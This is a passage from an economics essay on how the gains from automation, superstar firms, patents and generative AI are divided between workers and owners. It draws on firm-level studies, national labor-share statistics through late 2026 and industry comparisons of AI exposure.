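Job totals also leave out what happens to the people who were already working at the firm. The best evidence on this is *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on how much each Dutch firm spent on automation, linked to its employees' earnings. A 2019 version covered 36,490 companies and around 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Trickle Down Disaster of Automation*. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers could compare workers whose employer had just made a big investment with similar workers whose employer invested later.

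Over five years, the average worker at an automating firm lost 9 percent of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year. Daily pay hardly changed. Almost all of the loss came from working fewer days, because more people left their employer and some spent time without a job. Losses were larger at small firms and among older workers and those with a mid-level education.

Many workers stayed and lost nothing, so others may have lost much more than the average of 9 percent. If one worker in ten had borne the entire loss, each would have lost nine-tenths of a year's pay. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study, found that government benefits made up for only part of the lost earnings. It also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. The study does not count people the firm would have hired if it had not automated.

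Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise found no negative effect on local jobs or wages from information technology other than robots. In both countries the harm came from machines that took over particular tasks, not from new equipment in general.

Robots are only a small part of automation, which also includes specialized machinery and software. In their later work on lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation of all kinds explains 52 percent of the growth in pay gaps between groups of American workers since 1980. About a fifth of automation's contribution came from workers losing jobs that had paid above the market rate. The estimate covers only differences between workers, so it doesn't show how much went to owners.

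### Dominant firms and markups

Labor's share can also fall without any machine taking over a task. Imagine an industry with two firms of equal size. The more productive firm pays out 40 percent of its value added in wages and the other pays out 70 percent, so labor's share in the industry is 55 percent. If the more productive firm grows to 70 percent of the industry's value added, labor's share drops to 49 percent, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income.

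Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that the growth of the biggest firms explains most of the fall in labor's share of income in the United States. Using business census data from 1982 onward, they found that labor's share changed little at the typical firm, but that sales shifted toward firms where it was low. Labor's share fell most in the industries where the biggest firms increased their share of sales the most.

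One objection is that a few firms can dominate nationally while local competition gets tougher. When a national chain opens a store in a small town, its national share goes up, but shoppers there have one more choice. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that concentration had risen nationally and fallen locally. This is a bigger problem for the monopoly explanation than for the theory of Autor and his co-authors, in which tougher competition helps the most productive firms grow.

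A more serious objection is that automation may be the reason some firms outgrow their rivals. The French firms that bought robots were already large, and they grew while labor's share of their income fell. The effects of automation and of the rise of dominant firms may therefore partly overlap, and adding up separate estimates would count the overlap twice.

Rising markups are bad for customers, though the growth of productive firms need not be. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup at listed American companies rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The increase came from the companies with the highest markups, while the typical company's markup barely changed.

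Company accounts do not give the cost of making one more unit, so economists have to infer it:

price ÷ cost of one more unit = (percentage rise in output when inputs rise by 1 percent) × (sales ÷ spending on those inputs)

The inputs are those a company can change quickly, such as materials and production workers. Suppose that output rises by 0.85 percent when these inputs rise by 1 percent, and that the company spends $70 on them for every $100 of sales. Then the price is 0.85 × 100/70 = 1.21 times the cost of producing one more unit, a markup of 21 percent.

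Now suppose the company spends $10 less on production and $10 more on software and marketing, which its accounts list as overhead. The formula gives a markup of 42 percent, although the company has not raised its prices or its profit. James Traina's *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) found that markups rose only modestly when overhead is counted as a cost. Defenders of the high estimate reply that overhead mostly does not grow with output, so it is not part of the cost of one more unit. A more basic criticism is that accounts usually record revenue but not the quantity of goods sold. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) show in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* that without quantities the method may reveal nothing about markups.

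The shift of sales toward firms with low labor shares is well documented, but how much markups rose is not, so the 61 percent figure is weak evidence of who gained.

### How firms share the gains from a patent

To measure what an employer does with a sudden gain, economists need different evidence, from firms that become more profitable for reasons unrelated to their workers. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) finds such firms among companies applying for their first US patent.

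A patent examiner first allows or rejects an application, and a rejected company can revise it and try again. Kline and colleagues compared companies that got an initial yes with those that got an initial no in the same technical field and year. Only about 8 percent got an initial yes. Before the decision, pay and profits moved in parallel in the two groups, and a company's size and finances did not help predict the outcome within a field and year. The researchers linked the applications to tax records for 9,732 companies, half of which had 17 employees or fewer.

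Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues also had to identify the valuable ones. They predicted each application's value from its features and those of the company, using earlier estimates of how much share prices rose when listed companies received patents. Initial approval had large effects for the top fifth of applications by predicted value and no detectable effect for the rest. This is reassuring, because a comparison that reflected something other than patents would probably have shown differences among the less valuable applications too.

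After the patent office approved a company's valuable patent application in its first decision, the company's surplus rose by about $12,400 per employee per year. Kline and colleagues define surplus as wages plus earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Pay rose by about $3,700 per employee, so workers got roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. That estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 10 to 57 cents. The companies' workforces also grew by about 22 percent.

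Average pay at these companies was about $57,000, or 85 percent of the $67,000 surplus per employee. Adding $3,700 to pay and $12,400 to the surplus raises pay by 6 percent but lowers labor's share of the surplus to 76 percent.

The gains were also very uneven within the companies. The groups in the table overlap.

| Group | Rise in average yearly pay |
|---|---|
| All employees | $3,700 |
| Employees who had been there since the application | $7,800 |
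| Inventors | $16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | $2,200 |
| Men | $5,900 |
| Women | none detected |
| Best-paid quarter of employees | $8,100 |
| Other three quarters | none detected |
| New hires | none detected |

Raises for company officers, who are mostly senior managers, were large enough that they alone could account for the whole increase in average pay. The 30 cents described as the workers' share includes these raises. Kline and colleagues could not rule out small increases for everyone else. They did find gains of 6 to 8 percent among long-standing employees in the upper half of the pay scale, including the quarter just above the median, so top executives probably did not receive all of the gains.

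Kline and colleagues think the pattern reflects how hard people are to replace. They estimate that replacing one more long-standing employee cost these companies about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so it was worth paying these employees to stay. The groups that got the largest raises also became the most likely to stay. Each additional dollar of surplus per employee raised the pay of long-standing employees by about 61 cents, or 48 cents if inventors are left out. New hires had no such bargaining power, because the company could find others at the market wage.

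### Which lessons apply to AI

Robots replaced welders and assemblers, and the losses fell mostly on people with low or middling pay. Generative AI, by contrast, mainly affects office work, much of which pays well. If it displaces well-paid people, pay gaps among workers could narrow even as labor's share of income falls. Some of these people also own a lot of shares, which would make up for part of their loss.

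Office jobs are less concentrated in particular towns than car manufacturing jobs. Comparing places worked well for studying robots because some places had many and others almost none. AI use should vary less between places, so a similar loss of jobs would be harder to detect. Layoffs caused by AI would probably still hurt local shops and builders, as those caused by robots did, because people who lose their jobs spend less.

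It is unclear whether AI will affect workers more like the automation that left Dutch workers with fewer days of work or like the computers that did not. An AI assistant that suggests answers to a call-center agent resembles those computers, while software that handles the call by itself is closer to the earlier automation. Firms can buy both, sometimes from the same supplier, so studies of AI's effect on workers need to record how firms use it as well as whether they do.

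The length of the lag in British wages is a poor guide to how long wages might lag with AI. In Allen's account, the lag ended once Britain had accumulated enough capital, and firms are now building data centers far faster than Britain built mills and railways. But his mechanism raises wages only if people are needed to work alongside the new capital, which may not be true of AI.

The patent results apply better to companies that sell AI than to companies that buy it. A patent keeps rivals out, whereas any firm can subscribe to the same AI model as its competitors. Nvidia or a leading model developer has technology that rivals cannot easily copy, and its established staff are well placed to share in the profits.

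## What national statistics show about the shares of labor and capital

National statistics cover every firm and worker, so they capture what studies of single firms miss, such as jobs lost at a rival. But they also combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy, so they are better at showing whether income has moved from workers to owners than why.

### How the government computes the labor share

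Most American commentators quote the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figure for labor's share. The agency's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines this share as the compensation a sector pays for work, divided by the sector's value added in current dollars. The figure covers nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit organizations and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Self-employed people receive no wage, so the BLS assumes that an hour of their work is worth as much as an employee's.

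Labor's share of GDP or of national income has a wider base than this figure, though news reports often use those names for it. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' compensation at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, so 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including sales taxes and homeowners' implicit rent, but employees' compensation leaves out what self-employed people earn. The two measures differ in level, but both are at record lows.

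Output in current dollars is the quantity produced times its price, so the BLS measure is equivalent to:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

Labor's share holds steady only if hourly pay grows as fast as productivity and prices combined. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unit labor costs, which are hourly pay divided by productivity, fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, so hourly pay must have risen at about 2.9 percent. The drop in labor's share that quarter implies that the prices of business output rose at about 2 percent, so pay would have had to rise at about 5.7 percent to keep the share steady.

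### The series since 1947

Governor Barr said that labor's share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The fall sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. The share peaked slightly above Barr's range, at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

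The labor share fell again in the third quarter. The BLS also publishes the share as an index, with 2017 set at 100, so one index point is a little over half a percentage point of the labor share. The table's figures through early 2025 come from releases of early 2026, and the later ones come from the November 5 release.

| Quarter | Labor share index (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Late 2018 | 100.1 |
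| Late 2019 | 99.6 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 96.2 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 96.6 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 97.9 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 95.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 95.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 94.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 93.7 |

The labor share fell by 0.7 percent, or about a third of a percentage point, from the second to the third quarter. Over a full year, it fell by 1.6 percent, or almost one percentage point.

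The BLS revises these figures as better data on pay and output arrive. It initially estimated a labor share of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. A month later, the BLS had cut the estimate to 53.7 percent, according to Quartz (2026). It also revised the growth of unit labor costs in the previous quarter from 4.6 percent to 2.1 percent. The first estimate of the labor share for the second quarter was 52.9 percent, according to *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026), and the second was 52.8 percent.

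News outlets reported both first-quarter estimates as record lows. The November figures no longer show a record, because the share in the first quarter of 2026 is now slightly higher than in the third quarter of 2025. A record set by a few tenths of a point is therefore unreliable until the BLS has revised the estimate. Revisions of this size are far too small to explain the fall of about 11 points since 2000.

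### Profits

Corporate profits have risen as labor's share has fallen. Profits grew by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while nominal GDP grew by 6 percent, according to *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) puts after-tax profits at 12.2 percent of GDP in that quarter, up from 5.8 percent in 2000 and 10.7 percent at the end of 2024. Baker calculates that the increase since 2000 is worth $2.1 trillion a year.

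The comparison with 2000 exaggerates what workers have lost to owners. Profits were unusually low that year because wages had grown faster than profits during the boom that was ending. Congress has since cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which raised after-tax profits without reducing wages. This measure of profits also includes what American companies earn abroad. The rise since late 2024 is harder to attribute to these factors, because it took less than two years and the tax rate did not change.

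Baker's figures by industry give some idea of what drove the increase.

| Industry | Rise in profits, 2019 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |
| GDP, for comparison | 53.5% |

Demand for AI probably explains a good part of the profit increase in computers and electronics, the industry that makes chips and servers, but it does not explain the increases in oil and drugs. The percentages measure growth, not size, so an industry that earned little in 2019, as oil companies did by their own standards, can have the largest percentage increase without accounting for most of the extra profit.

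Profits can also grow because firms have more capital. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, therefore looked at what nonfinancial companies earn per dollar of capital, the measure that Moll and colleagues single out in their models. Phillips reports that Feroli found this return was above historical norms through early 2026 and had shifted up between the years before the pandemic and the years after it. A lasting rise fits the view that owners are keeping part of the gains, but this one began too early for generative AI to have started it.

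Barr linked the shift toward profits to inequality, saying that middle-class households live mainly on paychecks while wealthy ones get much of their income from investments and businesses. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of household finances, the median household had $215,000 in wealth, and a household needed $16.3 million to be in the richest 1 percent. Barr roughly estimated that the 400 richest Americans' share of national wealth rose from 3 percent in 2022 to 4 percent.

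### Real pay and inflation

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. Their living standards depend on how fast wages rise relative to prices. The best official source for this is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). The BLS asks about 6,600 private workplaces what they pay in some 28,000 jobs. It holds the mix of occupations and industries fixed, so the index does not rise just because low-paid staff have left.

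In the year to September 2026, wages and salaries in private industry rose 3.1 percent. After inflation, they fell 0.6 percent, which implies consumer prices rose about 3.7 percent. The cost of benefits rose 3.9 percent, so total compensation fell only about 0.3 percent after inflation. But higher spending on benefits does not always make employees better off, because an employer may be paying more for the same health insurance.

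If prices had risen by 2 percent, the Federal Reserve's target, the same raises would have increased workers' real pay by about 1 percent instead of leaving them worse off. Employers might have given smaller raises if inflation had been lower, so this is an upper limit on how much inflation reduced real pay. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon described real pay in the second quarter as “flat to slight contraction” after a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. According to Hiring Lab, real hourly compensation in the first quarter was still 1.4 percent higher than a year before, although it had already started to slip.

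Union members' wages rose by 4.3 percent before inflation, compared with 3 percent for nonunion workers. After inflation, the union increase was about 0.6 percent. The difference is consistent with the idea that bargaining power affects who gains, but one year is weak evidence because union contracts often fix raises several years ahead. Union raises can therefore lag behind other raises in some years and outpace them in others.

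Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over roughly the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since labor's share fell by 1.6 percent, hourly pay must have risen by about 0.5 percent relative to the prices of what businesses sell. It fell relative to the prices of what households buy. Crafts drew the same distinction between the two kinds of prices for the Industrial Revolution. On both measures, American workers' hourly pay lagged well behind their productivity.

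### How much of the fall is a matter of measurement

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in a September 15, 2026 note, reported by Fortune, that about 3 points of a 7.5-point fall in the labor share, or 40 percent, come from how statisticians classify income, and that the other 4.5 points or so are real. Barr also said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

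Much of the dispute concerns people who own the business they work in. Suppose a doctor's clinic earns $500,000 a year from the doctor's own work. If the doctor takes it all as salary, it counts as labor income. If the doctor takes only $200,000 as salary and leaves the rest as profit, the national labor share falls even though the work is the same. American tax law has encouraged this since 1986, when Congress lowered the top rate on personal income below the rate on corporate profits. Many owners then switched to S corporations, whose profits are taxed on the owner's personal return. Owners also save payroll tax by taking less as salary.

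Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues, in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, used tax records to estimate how much of this profit is really pay for the owners' work. They attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to pay being relabeled as profit. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found a related problem with the BLS's assumption about self-employed people, which increasingly understated what those people earned from their work. This explained about a third of the published fall up to then. Relabeling fits a slow decline over decades, but it is a poor explanation for the sharp drop since early 2025, because business owners do not all reorganize at once.

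Depreciation also distorts the labor share. Machines and software wear out or become obsolete, and a firm has to replace them before its owners gain anything. The standard labor share does not account for this because it divides by output before depreciation. Suppose a firm has value added of 100, pays 60 in wages and spends 10 on replacing equipment. Labor's share is 60 percent of value added, and 66.7 percent of the 90 left after depreciation. If the firm then moves to software and chips that wear out faster, depreciation might rise to 15 and value added to 105, with wages still at 60. The standard labor share falls to 57.1 percent, but the share after depreciation is still 66.7 percent and the owners earn no more than before.

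Benjamin Bridgman found in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (2018) that the decline in labor's share in the United States looks considerably less unusual after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. Depreciation is becoming more important because the chips in a data center may be out of date within a few years. But it cannot explain record profits, because companies subtract it before they report a profit. If depreciation alone explained the decline, labor's share would fall while the profit share stayed flat.

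Statisticians also changed how they treat spending on software and research, which they used to count as an ordinary business cost and now count as investment that adds to output. The change raised measured value added without raising wages. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argue in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that it explains the entire long-run fall in labor's share. This goes too far as a claim about who gained, because most of the income from software and patents, after the cost of replacing them, goes to the companies' owners.

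Stock pay is the hardest to classify. The national accounts count gains on the most common kind of stock option as wages but miss other kinds, such as those whose gains are taxed as investment income. An early employee of a start-up may therefore earn millions of dollars that never appear as labor income. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan found in *Human Capitalists* that including more of this pay makes the long-run fall in labor's share considerably smaller. An AI engineer may also earn shares for years before being free to sell them. The wage statistics may record nothing until then, and so understate how well the people who build AI are doing in the meantime.

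### Without the top earners

These corrections raise labor's share by moving income from capital to labor, but they don't change what a nurse or a warehouse worker earns. The doctor with a clinic and the engineer with shares, whose income is moved, count as workers in the statistics but are also among the best-paid people in the country.

Labor's share of output falls further when top earners' pay is excluded. According to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to labor unions, the top 1 percent of earners received 7.3 percent of all wages in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 2020. If, in round numbers, labor's share of output falls from 62 to 53 percent while the top 1 percent's share of all pay rises from 7 to 14 percent, the share of output going to the other 99 percent of workers falls from 57.7 to 45.6 percent. That is a drop of 12 points, compared with 9 for labor as a whole.

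The measurement dispute therefore affects each part of the claim about AI differently. If Goldman Sachs's economists are right, owners have taken less from workers than the BLS series suggests. Ordinary workers, however, have lost more than it suggests, because highly paid people took part of labor's share.

### Productivity and typical pay

EPI's best-known comparison sets productivity against the pay of typical workers, rather than measuring the labor share. EPI finds that since 1978 productivity has risen by 80.5 percent and a typical worker's pay by 26 percent. It defines typical workers as production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up about four-fifths of the private workforce. Its productivity measure excludes depreciation, which avoids the problem with fast-aging software.

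Critics object first that EPI adjusts pay for consumer prices but productivity for output prices, and consumer prices have risen faster. If the difference were 0.3 percent a year for 45 years, using output prices for both would raise the measured growth in pay from 26 percent to about 44 percent and close nearly a third of the gap. The objection is right for employers, who cannot share revenue they never received if their prices lag behind the cost of living, but changing the index does not make workers any better off.

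Some critics also object that EPI compares the average worker's output with a typical worker's pay. Martin Feldstein argued in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that average compensation, adjusted with output prices, had grown almost as fast as productivity. But the average includes executives and other top earners, so it could keep up with productivity even if most workers had received none of the gains. Feldstein's result suggests that capital did not take the gains, at least before 2008, but workers divided them very unequally. EPI's own researchers, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, similarly attribute more than two-thirds of the gap to inequality, mostly among workers, and the rest to price indexes in *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015).

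A gap between productivity and pay also doesn't show whether higher productivity still raises pay. Pay might have stopped responding to productivity, or it might still respond while something else holds it down. In *Productivity and Pay*, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2017) tried to tell which by checking whether American pay grew faster in periods when productivity did, between 1973 and 2016. When productivity growth was one percentage point higher, average and median pay growth was 0.7 to 1 point higher, and pay growth for production and nonsupervisory workers was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher.

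These results suggest that the link between productivity and pay has weakened for ordinary workers but has not broken. If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point for ten years and the old relationship held, the median worker would earn about 7 to 10 percent more than otherwise. This is the best statistical support for the optimistic view of AI. But the relationship comes from a period when technology mostly made people more productive at work that still needed them, so it may not hold for AI that can do the whole job.

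Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap. If it did, the gap should have widened most when productivity grew fastest. They found little evidence of this, which points toward causes such as weaker unions or less competition. Their test would miss "so-so" automation, which adds little to productivity.

### Was it AI?

Most of the fall in labor's share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Roughly two-thirds of the drop since 2000 had happened by the end of 2019, and more than four-fifths had happened by the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. GDN Online lists weaker unions, factories moving to cheaper countries, and automation as the usual explanations for the decline in those decades. Krugman, who expects AI to slow wage growth, also says that labor's share was falling rapidly before the AI boom.

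The timing does not rule out AI as a cause of the most recent decline in labor's share. The share barely moved between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024 and rose in early 2025. It then fell by more than 2 percentage points in a year and a half, while AI spending and use grew quickly. An old trend alone would not easily explain why the decline stopped for more than a year and then resumed much faster.

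If AI is making firms much richer, it should also be raising productivity, or output per hour. Daco thinks the recent productivity gains largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and caution about hiring after firms took on too many people in the pandemic. The long-run figures support him. Quartz reports that productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to early 2026, the same as its average since 1947. Growth was fast in the third quarter, at 3.6 percent, but unremarkable over the year, and manufacturing productivity hardly grew.

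AI could still have raised productivity if productivity growth would otherwise have slowed. It could also have lowered labor's share without a productivity boom, because firms can stop hiring when they expect AI to do the work later, or use it to replace people at a small saving. National totals cannot rule out either possibility. But higher prices explain the latest figures at least as well. Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen attributed the second-quarter jump in profits to higher prices, and an oil shock was raising consumer prices at the same time.

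AI investment also adds less to GDP than the amount spent would suggest, because the United States imports many of the computers that fill its data centers. Net imports of these computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion in 2023, according to figures that the economist Joseph Politano compiled and Roytburg cites. An imported server adds to GDP as investment and subtracts the same amount as an import, so it has no net effect until someone uses it to produce something. Companies can therefore spend heavily on AI without producing much domestic income for workers and owners to divide.

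Barr named three explanations researchers give for labor's falling share: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. He thought all three could influence AI's future effects. But so far he saw "relatively little displacement of workers by AI," according to Prokerala's *US* (2026).

Daco cites the 1990s as a more hopeful precedent. A handful of technology companies made the big investments and gained first, and then cheaper software spread and wages rose across the economy. AI may not follow the same timetable, and Daco says labor's share could fall below 50 percent.

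### Other rich countries

If technology alone lowered labor's share of income in the United States, the share should also have fallen in Germany, France and Japan, where firms bought the same computers and many used more robots. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that labor's share had fallen in most countries and industries. They attributed about half of the decline to cheaper machines and software, which led firms to replace workers with them.

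Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton challenged the idea of a global decline in labor's share in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020). In many countries, the corporate accounts that economists use include rental housing, and rents have risen. Rent is almost all capital income, so higher rents lower labor's share even if the split between wages and profits in other businesses hasn't changed. Countries also treat self-employed people differently in these accounts. After making the figures comparable, Gutiérrez and Piton found that labor's share had fallen in the United States but stayed fairly stable in most other advanced economies.

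If they are right, the long American decline probably owes more to American conditions, such as tax incentives, weak unions and the growth of the biggest firms, than to technology that everyone could buy. Their data end before generative AI, and the same comparison is less useful for judging AI's effects. The leading Western AI developers and chip designers are American, so much of what foreign customers pay for AI becomes profit in the United States. Labor's share could therefore fall in America and hold steady in Europe even if AI were the cause. Countries that use a lot of AI but sell little would provide a better test of its effect on workers, because the profits of AI companies could not explain a falling labor share there.

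## Studies of firms and industries that use or sell AI

Oil prices, tax cuts and long-running trends all affect the national figures, so economists try to isolate AI's effect by comparing industries or firms that differ in their exposure to it. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) is one of the broadest American comparisons, using records that cover nearly all US employers. Its main finding is that workers have received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output due to AI.

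### How the comparison works

Makridis and Johnston describe their method in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. They start with the jobs each industry had in each state before the pandemic and score occupations by their exposure to generative AI. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma, so its exposure differs between the two states. They then follow each industry in each state from 2017 to 2024.

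Anything that affects a whole state or a whole industry in a given year cancels out of the comparison. Suppose oil output grows 12 percent in Texas and 7 percent in Oklahoma, while other industries grow 3 points faster in Texas than in Oklahoma. The oil price cannot explain the gap, because it affected both states. A general boom in Texas explains 3 of the 5 points, and the method attributes the other 2 to AI exposure. It would also attribute to AI the effect of anything else that favored the exposed part of an industry in particular states, such as oil companies moving their head offices to Houston.

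Makridis and Johnston report the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to AI, which is roughly an industry's typical distance from the average. By 2024, a rise of that size had increased output by about 10 percent, employment by 3.9 percent and the total wage bill by 4.8 percent. Most of the growth in the wage bill therefore came from hiring, and pay per worker rose by only about 0.9 percent. Census survey data on individuals show a similar increase in hourly wages, of 1.0 to 1.1 percent in 2023 and 2024.

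All of these are differences between more and less exposed industries, so they do not measure a national gain. If a programmer moves from a less exposed industry to a more exposed one, the employment gap between the two widens by two jobs, but total employment does not change. Makridis and Johnston acknowledge that they do not study movement between sectors.

### Twenty-nine cents of each dollar

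The 29 cents depends on one more number, labor's share of output, which Makridis and Johnston take to be roughly 60 percent. Consider an industry that produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. A 10 percent rise takes output to 110, and a 4.8 percent rise takes wages to 62.88, so workers get 2.88 of the extra 10:

workers' part of each extra dollar = 0.60 × (4.8 ÷ 10) = 0.288

Makridis and Johnston also write that AI exposure lowers labor's share by five percentage points per standard deviation, but their own numbers imply a fall of about 2.8 points. If wages start at 60 and output at 100, a 4.8 percent rise in wages and a 10 percent rise in output bring them to 62.88 and 110, which makes labor's share 57.2 percent. The five probably comes from subtracting 10 from 4.8, which gives the approximate percent change in the share, not the change in percentage points. A 5 percent fall from 60 is only about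 3 points.

The output figure is uncertain too. Johnston and Makridis put the rise in output at 7 percent in the paper's abstract, and they do not reconcile this with the 10 percent figure either there or in ProMarket. The 7 percent may be the average effect since 2021, and the 10 percent the increase reached by 2024. The table shows how much the result depends on which figure is used, assuming that wages rise by 4.8 percent in every case.

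| Rise in output | Workers' part of each extra dollar | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 60 cents | 60.0% |
| 7% | 41 cents | 58.8% |
| 10% | 29 cents | 57.2% |

If 7 percent is an average over several years, the matching rise in wages is probably also below 4.8 percent, which would bring the 41 cents back down. It seems safe to say that wages grew more slowly than output in exposed industries. The exact split is much less certain because it is a ratio of two estimates, each with a margin of error.

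Makridis and Johnston describe the other 71 cents as profit, but it also has to cover worn-out equipment, interest and business taxes. The payroll census they use also leaves out what employers spend on health insurance. Because their method compares each industry with itself in other states, it misses any gains that firms passed on to customers through nationwide price cuts.

### AI that assists and AI that works alone

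Johnston and Makridis also separate jobs where AI makes people more productive but still needs their judgment from jobs where it can do the tasks by itself. Employment rose by about 4 percent and wages grew where AI assists people. They found no significant effect on employment where AI can work alone, though total wages fell slightly.

This is roughly what the task model predicts, but the second result is not stable. Johnston's summary of an earlier paper with Makridis, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative AI*, reports that employment fell by 1.4 percent where AI substitutes for labor, and that the number of workplaces also fell. Both papers cover 2017 to 2024 and use much the same method. If a modest change in the analysis can turn a loss of jobs into no detectable effect, neither result is strong evidence of how AI affects the workers it might replace. Both papers do report the 4 percent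 gain where AI assists.

Makridis and Johnston use radiology as an illustration. AI now flags anomalies in screening scans, yet American hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training places in 2025, 5.2 percent more than the year before. However, radiology is only one occupation, and it is heavily regulated.

The wage gains were uneven. By 2023 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure had raised hourly pay by these amounts:

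| Group | Rise in pay | Comparison group | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 1.4% | Non-graduates | 0.46% |
| Ages 22 to 30 | 1.4% | Ages 31 to 65 | 0.95% |
| Black workers | 1.4% | Other workers | 0.5% |
| Women | 1.1% | Men | 0.95% |

Makridis and Johnston's estimates are much larger when they don't limit comparisons to people in the same occupation. They conclude that many workers gained by moving to better-paid jobs, including new roles, as when coders become AI architects. As with robots, though, average pay may also have risen because the share of low-paid jobs fell. The evidence on young workers' employment suggests this possibility is worth checking.

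Job mobility seems to affect how much workers gain. Makridis and Johnston divided the states by how often people changed jobs between 2016 and 2019. Employment gains were concentrated in high-turnover states, while in low-turnover states employment did not grow and wages grew less. They blame rules that make it harder to move, such as occupational licensing, for leaving the gains with owners. The Economic Policy Institute blames employers' power to set wages, arguing that technology is largely neutral in itself but that powerful employers can use it to claim more of what a firm produces.

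The two explanations overlap, since an employer has more power over someone who cannot easily leave. Neither follows directly from the data. States where people changed jobs often before the pandemic may also be the ones that grew fastest after it, and exposed industries have more people to hire in a growing state.

### Effects that began before ChatGPT

Output and employment in exposed industries began growing faster than in less exposed ones in 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston argue that generative AI had already reached offices through business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers; Jasper, which writes marketing copy; and Microsoft products built on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They add that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139 percent in 2021.

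Those tools existed, but few businesses used them. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that 3.4 percent of American companies used AI of any kind in 2018, 5.2 percent in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023. Those figures include companies that used speech recognition or machine vision, and companies that had only tested AI. If AI users produced 5 percent of an industry's output in 2021, they would have had to increase their own output by 40 percent to raise the industry's by 2 percent. Big companies adopt AI more often, so users' share of output was probably larger than their share of firms, but it is still hard to see how AI could have raised an industry's output that much so early.

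The pandemic offers other explanations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that exposure to AI may correlate with over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, or exposure to tariffs. Programmers and bid writers, unlike drilling crews, could work from home in 2021. An industry might have grown faster in states where it had more office staff simply because they could work remotely. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also points out that AI models could do very little in 2022.

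Generative AI may well have contributed by 2023 and 2024, but the early start makes it unlikely that AI produced the whole 10 percent. If remote work or a boom in office industries produced part of it, the 29 cents partly reflects how firms divided gains that did not come from AI.

### What the national accounts show by industry

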